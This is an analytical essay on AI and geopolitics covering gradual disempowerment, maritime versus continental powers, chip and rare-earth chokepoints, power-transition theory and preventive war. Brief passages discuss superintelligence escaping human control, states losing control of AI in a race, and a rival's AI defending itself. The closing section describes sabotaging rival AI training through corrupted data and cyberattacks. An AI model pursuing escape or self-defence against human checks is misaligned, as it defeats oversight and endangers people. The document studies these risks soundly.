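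The evidence for the three arguments also varies in strength. The oil record bears directly on Drago and Laine's argument, though that record is disputed. Garfinkel relies on a theory of democratisation that he admits is hard to confirm. Kulveit and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that even rulers would lose control. This has no close precedent, because people have always staffed the institutions that ruled them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, which examines how AI could break democratic institutions, the economist Carvalho (2025) calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very bad.

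### Are people like horses?

In 2023 the historian Matthew Lowenstein offered a starker comparison, with horses, which people fed, housed and bred in huge numbers until engines did the work better. Ferguson gives the figures. Britain had about 1.3 million horses in 1811, 3.3 million in 1911 and 1.9 million in 1924. By 1965 only 21,000 still worked on British farms. He calls this a fall of 98 per cent, which must refer to farm horses alone, since a fall from 3.3 million to 21,000 would be more than 99 per cent. American farms had roughly 20 million horses at the peak, between 1910 and 1920, and 1.6 million in 1974. The United States has about 7 million horses today, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

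Lowenstein concludes from the history of horses that a less intelligent creature does well while a more intelligent one finds it useful, and is ruined soon after that stops. But the horse population fell because owners stopped breeding horses and sold the ones they had for slaughter. Nobody owns people in this way or decides how many children they have. Horses could not vote, hold property or go to court, and they never bargained with their owners, so their history can't show what happens to rights that people won by bargaining.

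From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants because sheep were more profitable. The tenants were legal persons, but most had no vote and no lasting claim to the land, and many had to emigrate. In 1884 Parliament extended the vote to many of the remaining small tenant farmers, known as crofters. Landlords needed them no more than before, but politicians now needed their votes. The crofters elected several MPs of their own the following year, and in 1886, after rent strikes and land occupations, Parliament protected them from eviction.

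Lowenstein could answer that a vote works only while someone enforces the result, and that he was writing about machines more intelligent than any government. If no human institution can control such machines, laws and property deeds will protect people only as far as the machines respect them. The comparison with horses therefore fits superintelligence that has escaped human control better than it fits AI that a government or company controls.

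### Reasons the link might hold

Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway kept its democracy after oil made the state rich, and Western democracies survived the end of the mass army. Democratic governments also rarely dare to cut pensions, even though retired people have mostly stopped working, don't fight, and cost the state a great deal. But younger voters expect to be old one day, and the workers who pay for pensions have parents, so they have reasons to defend pensions too. In each case the state lost one form of dependence on its people and kept others. Norway's government, for example, still needs Norwegians to run the country. No state has yet stopped needing its people's taxes, labour and military service all at once, so there is no historical evidence of how long a constitution would last after that.

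Ideas can also matter on their own. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, when many plantations still made money, and paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. A moral campaign had made slavery hard to defend, though a great revolt in Jamaica had also made it more dangerous to keep. In their study of armies, Onorato and colleagues also found that ideas mattered in combination with material conditions. Literacy, their rough measure of nationalism, had no effect on army size by itself, but it did where the railway network was large. Drago and Laine accept that culture is a strong force but expect incentives to outweigh it in the long run. They cite Morris's argument that farming societies almost everywhere came to value hierarchy, and industrial ones freedom and equality. If he is right, the belief that everyone deserves a say might fade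 once it stopped being useful, but this would take generations, leaving time to act on it.

People can use the power they have now, before AI weakens it. Voters and workers can interrupt AI's advance. Ferguson reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume AI will advance without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people are losing, require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them on its own may fall behind its rivals.

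Drago and Laine agree that good institutions won't be enough, but they are more afraid of putting AI under central control, even for safety. They would rather build defences against its misuse and then spread it widely, so that ordinary people remain worth bargaining with. They have a good point about money, because the $300,000 per Norwegian sits in a state fund and no citizen can withdraw a share in protest. An AI system that people owned and could switch off would give them something to withhold, but only if they also controlled the chips and electricity it ran on.

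## Maritime and continental powers

Countries can put pressure on one another by withholding something they need, much as citizens gain a say by withholding something their rulers need. A chokepoint is a place or an input that others need and that one state can deny them. For centuries the best-known chokepoints were at sea, such as the Strait of Gibraltar, and generations of writers have explained much of world politics by whether a state depends on the sea or the land. If they are right, a country's geography can help predict how it will treat AI, including whether it will sell access to everyone on the same terms or build a closed sphere of its own.

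A maritime power is a state that can defend itself mainly at sea and lives by trade. A continental power has strong neighbours on land, so its security depends chiefly on armies and territory. In *Interview*, Sarah Paine, a historian who taught at the U.S. Naval War College, explained the difference to the blogger Noah Smith. Britain is a maritime power because an invader can reach it only by crossing water. France has a long ocean coast, but it would remain a continental power even with a larger navy, because German armies have repeatedly crossed its land border.

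Neither term describes a form of government. France has been a democracy for most of the past 150 years and a continental power throughout. Japan is a group of islands, and in the 1930s the military dominated its government. Paine still expects some connection, because a large army near the capital can seize power and because sea trade gives many people a stake in how the government behaves. But when Smith mentioned coups in maritime states, including Athens in 411 BC and Cromwell's England, Paine replied that she had no data on which type has more coups.

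### Mahan, Mackinder and Spykman

The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan made the classic case for sea power in 1890, in a book excerpted in the American Historical Association's *The Influence of Sea Power on History*. He called the sea a "wide common", which ships can cross in any direction more cheaply than wagons can cross land. A country that produces goods for sale abroad wants to carry them in its own ships. The ships need a navy to protect them, and on long voyages they need friendly harbours, which is how trading posts grew into colonies. Britain also held places such as Gibraltar and Malta mainly for their military value. Mahan thought a peaceful country's navy would decline without merchant shipping to defend, and he used this to explain why the American fleet of his day was weak.

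In *The Geographical Pivot of History* (1904), the British geographer Halford Mackinder argued that the great age of sea power might be ending. He noted that goods sent by ship usually needed handling four times, at the factory, the export wharf, the import wharf and the inland warehouse, whereas a railway wagon could run straight from factory to warehouse. He therefore expected railways to open up the interior of Europe and Asia, which ships could not reach, and a vast economy to grow there beyond the influence of any navy. He feared that whoever controlled this "pivot area", perhaps Russia allied with Germany, would use its resources to build an unbeatable fleet.

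The Spectator (1904) responded within the week that the English love scientists' dreams but like them to have some connection with facts. The Soviet Union did later control the interior, and half of Europe as well, but its economy fell behind and world trade continued to go by sea, partly because of the shipping container. *The Strategic Significance of the South China Sea* (Paine, 2018) reports that containers cut the cost of loading a ship from $5.86 a ton to 16 cents. Mackinder was right about what railways would do, but he could not have known that containers would remove most of the handling costs on which he had based his case for them.

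In the discussion after Mackinder's lecture, the journalist Leo Amery made a forecast that has proved more accurate. He expected that location would matter less and less, and that the countries with the most industry and the best science, whether on an island or in the middle of a continent, would defeat the others.

The political scientist Nicholas Spykman corrected Mackinder in the 1940s, arguing that the most important region was the "rimland", the band of coastal countries from western Europe through the Middle East and India to China. *Rethinking Geopolitics*, an essay on all three writers, explains that Spykman wanted the United States to stop any one power from dominating it. He also denied that history was a simple contest between land powers and sea powers. Britain and Russia fought on the same side against Napoleon, and against Germany in both world wars, each time to stop a power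 based in the rimland.

### Paine's two kinds of order

Paine lists six conditions for being a full maritime power and credits them to Mahan, though her wording differs from his. A country needs a broad moat of ocean, good internal transport, reliable access to the open sea, a populous coast, people engaged in commerce, and a stable government that supports trade. China meets several of these but lacks the moat. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, counts 13 neighbours by land and seven by sea, and notes that Chinese ships must pass through narrow waters that an enemy could close.

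Paine thinks maritime and continental positions lead to different ideas about world order. A state protected by the sea can concentrate on getting rich through trade. It gains when its partners prosper, and it wants common rules because they make trade cheaper. A state with dangerous neighbours tries to weaken them, absorb them or put a buffer between itself and them. Each gain is a neighbour's loss, and the fighting destroys part of what the winner takes. Paine thinks this outlook has been ruinous since the Industrial Revolution, but its origin is understandable. By her figures, 8.5 million Soviet soldiers died in the Second World War, compared with 326,000 British and 295,000 American soldiers.

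Napoleon is one of her examples. After losing control of the sea in 1805, he tried to close the European continent to British goods. Britain found other markets, and France and its allies suffered more than Britain did. Russia kept trading with the British, so Napoleon invaded it and lost his army.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examined alliances over the past five centuries and found that states often combined against the strongest land power in Europe but were more likely to join the leading sea power than to oppose it. This gives some statistical support to Paine's view that other countries find a trading state less threatening, though the pattern may also reflect the fact that a navy is worse than an army at occupying neighbouring countries.

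The early history of the maritime states is less flattering. Hugo Grotius, a founder of international law, came from the Dutch Republic, a trading empire, and Paine thinks this was no coincidence. But Grotius wrote *The Free Sea* (1609) to defend the Dutch East India Company after one of its captains seized a Portuguese ship. When English negotiators quoted his arguments back to the Dutch in 1613, he answered that Dutch contracts with the spice islands shut the English out. England reserved much of its trade for English ships in 1651, and the two powers then fought three wars in 22 years. Britain did not repeal the last of these shipping laws until the middle of the nineteenth century, when its industry led the world and had little to fear from competitors.

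Paine's terms are also ambiguous, because "continental" can describe either a country's location or its strategy. In *Sarah C. M. Paine*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, she said that a continental location is a fact of geography and not a choice. But she also says that Japan adopted a continental strategy in the 1930s and dropped it after 1945, and that the United States has been drifting towards one by raising tariffs and talking of absorbing Canada and Greenland. If a country can change its strategy within a decade while its geography stays the same, a forecaster has to watch its policies as well as its location.

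### What this would mean for AI

Paine does not apply this scheme to the governance of AI. She comes closest in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, where she writes that sea powers want shared spaces in the air, in outer space and in "cyber" as well as at sea. In the 2023 interview, she urged engineers to consider whether their inventions favour dictatorships or democracies, and said she did not know the answer. Patel, not Paine, brought up AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Technological Pivot of History*, whose title adapts Mackinder's, goes further and argues that countries are drawing new geopolitical lines around AI and data.

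Extending Paine's argument to AI also requires assuming that the United States is still a maritime power and China a continental one, and that governments will treat AI as they have treated trade and territory. Washington would then favour open access under common rules. Companies would sell AI across borders, and states would agree on standards, perhaps through an international body. Beijing would prefer a closed sphere, in which China and the countries that depend on it used Chinese models on Chinese chips and outsiders had no say. If several large states took Beijing's approach, each would govern AI separately within its own sphere.

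Current behaviour fits this poorly. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. The US government has also done the most to restrict the sale of advanced chips. Commercial position may explain more of this than geography does, because a developer that is behind can win users by giving its models away, and one that is ahead has more to lose by doing so.

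A defender of Paine could reply that a maritime order is open only to those who keep its rules. Paine wants to exclude aggressive states through sanctions until they change, and she praises American export controls. But if both openness and exclusion count as maritime behaviour, the theory rules out very little. It would make a more definite prediction if it required exclusion to be conditional. We would then expect Washington to offer China terms for ending the controls, and to give its allies a real part in setting them.

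Britain's own record suggests that a trading state may well want to sell its products freely while restricting exports of the equipment used to make them. When Britain was the world's leading manufacturer, it sold cotton cloth to anyone who would buy, but until 1843 it restricted exports of the machines that made the cloth. The United States now sells AI services widely but tries to keep chipmaking equipment out of China.

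### Britain's telegraph cables

The undersea telegraph allows a closer test, because it was an information technology that a maritime power dominated. The first lasting cable across the Atlantic opened in 1866. British companies then built most of the world's network, and in 1892 they owned about two-thirds of it. In 1896 they also owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships. Singapore, a British colony, was the main market for gutta-percha, the tree gum that insulated the wires. Britain gained this position without a treaty. Other countries used British cables because they already existed and a rival network was expensive to build.

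In peacetime anyone could send a telegram at the published price, much as Paine would expect of a trading state. But whoever runs a network can read its messages and cut users off. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) calls these the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects. When French and British expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, the French government depended on British telegraph lines for news of its own officer. The next year, during the Boer War, Britain censored telegrams at Aden, which also disrupted messages to other countries' African colonies.

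An international convention of 1884 protected cables from damage but expressly did not restrict states at war. Hours after Britain entered the First World War in August 1914, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send its overseas messages by radio, which its enemies could overhear, or borrow the lines of neutral countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister used an American diplomatic line that passed through London to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read the telegram, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war.

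Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain also had a more ambitious plan in 1914, which was to wreck the German economy by denying it British shipping, banking and communications all at once. The measures also hurt British firms and American exporters, and within months the government had largely abandoned them. Other historians doubt that the plan was ever so definite. If Lambert is right, Britain could easily cut an enemy's cables but could not deny Germany all of these services without losing money and alienating friendly countries.

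Britain's advantage in cables lasted about fifty years. Other countries saw the danger and built alternatives. Germany had its own Atlantic cable by 1900, and France began laying lines to its colonies. After the First World War, the US Navy feared that the British-controlled Marconi company would dominate radio as British firms had dominated cables, so in 1919 it encouraged General Electric to create the Radio Corporation of America. By 1923 the British share of the world's cables had fallen to 43 per cent. A few years later short-wave radio, which Marconi had developed, took so much business from the cables that the British government arranged a merger of the cable and radio companies.

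### Chips, rare earths and computing capacity

The strongest chokepoint in AI today is the supply of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. British firms owned their cables, but the US government needs the cooperation of foreign governments and companies to control this supply. This strengthens Paine's warning that the United States weakens itself by quarrelling with its allies.

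Chip controls resemble a blockade. In *How Hitler almost starved Britain*, a lecture published by Patel, Paine describes a blockade as a maritime power's usual opening move in a major war. A blockade forces the enemy to fall back on its own, more expensive resources. Cutting a cable stops messages at once, but a chip embargo only slows a rival's growth, because chips that have already arrived go on working.

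Renting chips in a foreign data centre is more like sending a telegram through London, because the owner can see who the customer is and end the service at any time. Chinese developers had been using foreign data centres to rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this rented access entirely, according to unnamed sources in a Business Times report from the same month, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

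China's domestic chip supply is still far behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

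China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets in motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of magnet rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. But here too customers look for alternatives. After Chinese shipments to Japan stopped for a time during a dispute in 2010, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade.

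On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI itself, covering 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to the deployment of restricted models overseas but not to access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an AsiaOne report from that month. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model as long as it ran on machines in China, where the authorities could cut them off. The proposal is closer to the British cable network than to a closed continental sphere, because the network also served everyone until its owner chose to restrict access.

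How much these controls matter depends on how long they last and how fast AI develops. Paine argues that even leaky sanctions are worthwhile because a small loss of growth compounds. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3.5 ends up about 35 per cent smaller after thirty years. Her example is the contrast between North and South Korea, though their economic systems differ so much that sanctions can explain only part of it. For AI, thirty years is probably too long to wait. A delay of one or two years could be decisive if transformative AI arrives during that time, but could matter little if China has replaced the missing chips before it arrives.

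### Does the distinction still hold?

In *The end of maritime power*, a 2024 reply to Paine, the economist John Quiggin argues that ships are an old technology. They travel little faster than they did a century ago, while aircraft, missiles and telecommunications have improved enormously. Ukraine humiliated Russia's Black Sea Fleet even though its own navy hardly survived the first day of the war. Quiggin also thinks the importance of trade routes is exaggerated. He predicted that nobody would notice the effect on the world economy if fighting in the Middle East forced ships to take longer routes.

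Paine draws the opposite lesson from the Black Sea. If drones can close narrow waters, she argues, China is in more trouble than the United States, whose coasts face open oceans. She also points out that undersea cables carry 99 per cent of international communications, so telecommunications have not made the sea irrelevant. The effect of closing a trade route depends largely on whether ships have another way to go. Ships that avoid the Red Sea can sail round Africa, but a tanker leaving the Persian Gulf has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

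Quiggin is more convincing when he argues that maritime powers wrote rules that benefited themselves and then treated them as sacred principles. The cable convention of 1884 supports this, because its wartime exception most benefited the country with the most cables and the largest navy. China would have similar reasons to distrust common rules for AI if the United States wrote them.

Other critics think it is a mistake to choose between Mahan and Mackinder at all. The geographer Peter Hugill argues that trading states and territorial states occupied largely separate parts of the world until the late nineteenth century, when new technology ended the separation. Both of today's leading AI powers are mixtures of the two types. The United States conquered much of a continent before it became a sea power, and Paine herself describes its early foreign policy as continental. China has contested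 land borders, but it is also the world's largest exporter and has built a huge navy. Harmon, in *Innovation and Historical Continuity in Great Power Competition*, calls China a "mixed power". China's Belt and Road Initiative, which *Mahan and Mackinder* connects with Mackinder's ideas, pays for seaports as well as railways.

The objection most specific to AI is that software can move without ships. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can send across the world in a little over two hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a spy has stolen them, no navy or customs service can retrieve them.

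But running a model for millions of people takes many chips, and the factories that make them can't be copied over the internet. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. Beijing claims the island, and the American navy might have to defend it. Paine told Patel that an invasion would level Taiwan and that China would do better to trade with it. If Beijing invades anyway, the world's supply of AI chips could depend on who controls the sea around the island.

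## Rising powers, declining powers and preventive war

A war over Taiwan would probably set the United States, the world's leading state, against China, the state closest to overtaking it. Scholars call a period when a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one a power transition, and many think war is more likely at such times. One reason is that the declining state may start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Transformative AI could shift power between countries much faster than factories and railways did. A government that expected a rival to gain power this way might attack or sabotage the rival's AI project before it was complete. Fear of this could affect who builds AI and how much of their work they let others see.

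### Athens and Sparta

Athens and Sparta fought on the same side against the Persian invasion of 480 BC. Over the next half-century Athens turned its wartime alliance into an empire whose members paid it tribute, and it had the strongest fleet in Greece. Sparta and its allies went to war with Athens in 431 BC, and by 404 BC Athens had lost its fleet, its walls and its empire.

Thucydides, who served as an Athenian general in the Peloponnesian War, separated each side's public complaints from what he considered the truest cause, the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. One complaint concerned Corcyra, now Corfu, which had a large fleet and was fighting Corinth, an ally of Sparta. In 433 BC Athens agreed to defend Corcyra, partly to keep that fleet out of Corinthian hands. Corinth pressed Sparta to fight and hinted that it would look for another protector if Sparta refused.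 The Spartan king Archidamus advised waiting a few years to gather money and ships, but the assembly voted for war.

In a well-known English translation, Thucydides says that Sparta's fear made the war with Athens "inevitable". The Greek verb can also mean that fear pressured the Spartans to fight, which leaves them more choice. The historian Donald Kagan doubted Thucydides' explanation. He argued that Athens had gained little power since making peace with Sparta in 446 BC, and that the war came from bad decisions in a quarrel between smaller cities.

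### Two theories of power transition

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski turned the idea into a general theory in *World Politics* (1958). He expected war to be more likely when two states were about equal in power, whereas many scholars then believed that a balance of power kept the peace because neither side could count on winning. In his theory, a dominant state sets rules that suit it, and weaker states put up with them because they have no chance of changing them. Industrialisation then gives one of the weaker states a larger economy and a more capable government. If that state dislikes the rules, war becomes likely as it catches up with the dominant state. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler studied the strongest states since the mid-nineteenth century and found that major wars broke out in about half of the periods when one was overtaking another, and in none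 of the other periods.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains why leading states decline. Defending a dominant position gets more expensive, the population consumes more and invests less, and other countries learn the techniques that made the leader rich. International rules still favour the old leader, so the rising state has growing reason to demand new ones. The leader can raise more revenue, give up some commitments, or, as Sparta did in Gilpin's reading, choose to destroy the challenger while it still can.

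The two theories differ on which state starts the war. Organski worried mainly about an impatient challenger, while Gilpin thought a frightened leading state might strike first. Other schools doubt that either has to happen. *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (Lynch and Hoffman, 2020) describes liberal theories, which hold that trade and shared institutions can keep a transition peaceful, and constructivist theories, which hold that the outcome depends on how leaders and peoples come to see each other.

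### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized the idea as "Thucydides's Trap", most fully in his book *Destined for War* (2017). The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which Allison's team compiled, lists sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power challenged a major ruling power, of which twelve ended in war.

Allison's team looked for a rapid shift in relative power that threatened to displace the ruling state, according to a passage quoted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* (2016). They relied on historians' accounts to decide which states were rising and which were ruling, and set no numerical threshold. The four peaceful cases are Spain's overtaking of Portugal in the late fifteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain around 1900, the Cold War, and reunified Germany's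 growing influence in Europe since 1990.

*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) faults the study for unclear definitions, omitted variables and biased selection. The war between the United States and Japan shows why definitions matter. Japan was rising in Asia, but its economy in 1941 was only a fraction of the size of America's, so it was in no position to displace the United States. It attacked partly because an American oil embargo would soon have crippled its navy. This was a preventive war started by the weaker state, which expected to fall further behind.

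Other causes could also explain the wars. Louis XIV and Napoleon both tried to dominate their neighbours, and those neighbours might have fought them even if the balance of power had been steady. The cases also overlap, since Germany is the rising power in four of the sixteen.

Selection bias could distort the headline figure more than any other problem. Historians write much more about rivalries that led to wars than about those that faded away, so a search through histories will tend to miss peaceful cases. If the team missed eight of these, the rate of war would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. The rate is higher in a volume edited by the military historian James Lacey, where only two of fifteen rivalries avoided a major direct clash, according to Lynch and Hoffman. But the volume drew its cases from "great strategic rivalries", so it may have the same bias.

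Allison does not claim to have found a statistical law. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, notes that an appendix to *Destined for War* discusses the objection that sixteen cases are too few. The name is also disputed. In SupChina's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), the historian Arthur Waldron says that Kagan and Ernst Badian long ago proved that Thucydides's text contains no such trap. McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, concedes that Allison's interpretation of Thucydides has problems but calls Waldron's review superficial. Even if Waldron is right about the Greek text, his objection tells us little about Allison's sixteen cases.

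### Britain and Germany before 1914

Allison compares Germany's challenge to Britain before the First World War with Athens's challenge to Sparta, and the economic figures support the comparison. American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy* reports that Britain produced 22.9 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1880 but had fallen to third place by 1913, behind the United States and Germany. Many British officials, already alarmed by the German fleet, thought Germany meant to dominate Europe.

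Yet Britain did not attack Germany to stop its rise. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour, as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king replied that Fisher must be mad. The German navy never came close to overtaking Britain's. In 1906 Britain had 61 battleships to Germany's 31, and from 1912 Germany gave priority to its army.

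The German government was more afraid of Russia. Russia had a much larger population, a fast-growing economy, and an army expansion programme due to finish in 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border more quickly. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that this fear of decline drove Germany's decisions that summer.

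On this view, Germany was the declining power and Russia the rising one. Britain joined the war after Germany invaded Belgium, because it feared that a German victory would upset the balance of power in Europe. Other historians give more weight to alliances, mobilisation plans and misjudgements in several capitals, and generals often call for war without getting it. Allison's team was right to record a war, but counting outcomes can't show whether Britain's fear of Germany or Germany's fear of Russia did more to cause it.

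The United States was overtaking Britain at the same time and by a wider margin. Britain gave way in disputes over Venezuela and the Alaskan border, and left the western Atlantic largely to the Americans. The United States was an ocean away and had only 15 battleships in 1906, so its growth threatened Britain's markets more than its territory.

### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree on who would win should both gain from settling without a fight. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth $100 billion. The stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each side $10 billion. Fighting is worth $60 billion to the stronger state and $20 billion to the weaker, so both do better under any settlement that gives the stronger between $60 billion and $80 billion.

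In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states so often miss such settlements. He answered partly that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to bluff, and partly that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger, and under anarchy no court will hold it to its word. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

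A two-period model shows how this works. In each period, the two states contest a prize worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later. Fighting reduces its payoff by c, and the winner of a war now gets the prize in both periods. The declining state weights the second period by d, which is less than 1.

If the declining state attacks now, it expects to gain p₁(1 + d) − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting, which is p₂ − c. The declining state therefore attacks now if

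p₁(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p₂ − c)

If p₁ is 0.8, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, attacking now is worth 1.42. If the state's chance of winning will drop to 0.1, waiting is worth only 1.00, so the state attacks. If its chance will drop only to 0.7, waiting is worth 1.54, so the state waits. It attacks when its chance will fall below about 0.57.

Both states could do better by bargaining than by fighting. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, it can expect only 0.28 from the war. A bargain that gave the declining state 1.5 over the two periods would leave the rising state with 0.4. But the declining state would have to receive part of its share in the second period, when the rising state could refuse to hand it over.

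In the model, the speed of change matters most, meaning how far the odds move before the two states can bargain again. The current odds matter too. With these values of c and d, a state with less than about a 58 per cent chance of winning now would never attack, however poor its future prospects, because today's prize is worth more to it than the gamble of attacking.

Even a small shift in power can cause a war if the winner keeps the prize for long enough. Suppose the winner would keep it in every future period instead of only two. With the same costs and discounting, a drop in a state's odds of winning from 80 to 77 per cent would then be enough to cause a war. This matters for AI because some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the others permanently.

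### Would states attack to stop a rival's AI?

The argument from power transitions to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could greatly change the odds between great powers within a few years.
2. A government that was falling behind would notice in time to act.
3. The leader could not credibly promise to leave its advantage unused.
4. An attack could stop the leader's project at a bearable cost.
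5. So a government may attack before a rival completes transformative AI.

AI may reverse the usual roles of rising and declining power. Most accounts of the world economy treat China as the rising power, but the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. If the United States pulled further ahead, China's odds in a war would fall, and China would have a motive for a preventive attack. The United States would have the same motive if it expected China to overtake it.

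Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss these premises most fully in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a state that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI itself. They take the first premise seriously because AI systems already help to build their successors, which could speed up progress sharply. Sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant designs must go through procurement, manufacturing and training before they change the military balance, which would give rivals more time to respond and bargain.

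Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments would notice in time. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which makes an early attack less likely. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead. Fearon described this problem of hidden strength. The two governments might then fight because both expected to win, even if neither feared decline.

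The third premise is strong today, because no outside body could stop a state from using superintelligence as it liked. AI might eventually weaken this premise by helping states monitor arms agreements or make commitments they can't break. But these tools would have to be in place and trusted by both sides before either side gained a decisive lead.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone could eliminate a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over work that might look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very fast. An AI race would also raise the stakes in the dispute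 over Taiwan, which could already lead to war.

The early nuclear age gives reasons to be cautious about the whole argument. While the United States had the only atomic bombs, its leaders knew the monopoly would end. Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war, or even attacking it, before it could build its own. The United States did neither. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and an unprovoked war would have horrified the American public. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

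Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing for superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could push it into one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should win a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would not attack while America was building that lead.

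### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of preventive attack to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they compare with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. No state would try to dominate the world through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. They think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have recognised it.

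*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state could escalate its attacks on a rival's AI projects. The state would begin by spying on the developers. It could then secretly degrade training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. Next it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, if those failed, attack physically. Burying a data centre would offer only limited protection, because insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper estimates that a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

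Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They suggest building large data centres far from cities. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make them less likely to attack data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

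A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of war because the attacker would lose much less by carrying it out, but sabotage may only delay the target. Stuxnet, a computer worm cited as a model for such attacks, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI developer could restore a damaged model from a backup or move the work to another site, so a rival might have to attack repeatedly, with a growing chance of retaliation.

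Sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Training often goes wrong on its own, so, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, sabotage can be disguised as an accident. But a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will not be deterred by it. An attack it can recognise sends a clearer warning but gives it a stronger reason to retaliate.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that is hard to miss. In deterrence by sabotage, it has to act before the danger has appeared, which means deciding which training run or research result would give a rival dominance. If it waits too long, the rival's AI may be able to defend itself, and if it acts too early, it may attack an ordinary commercial project.

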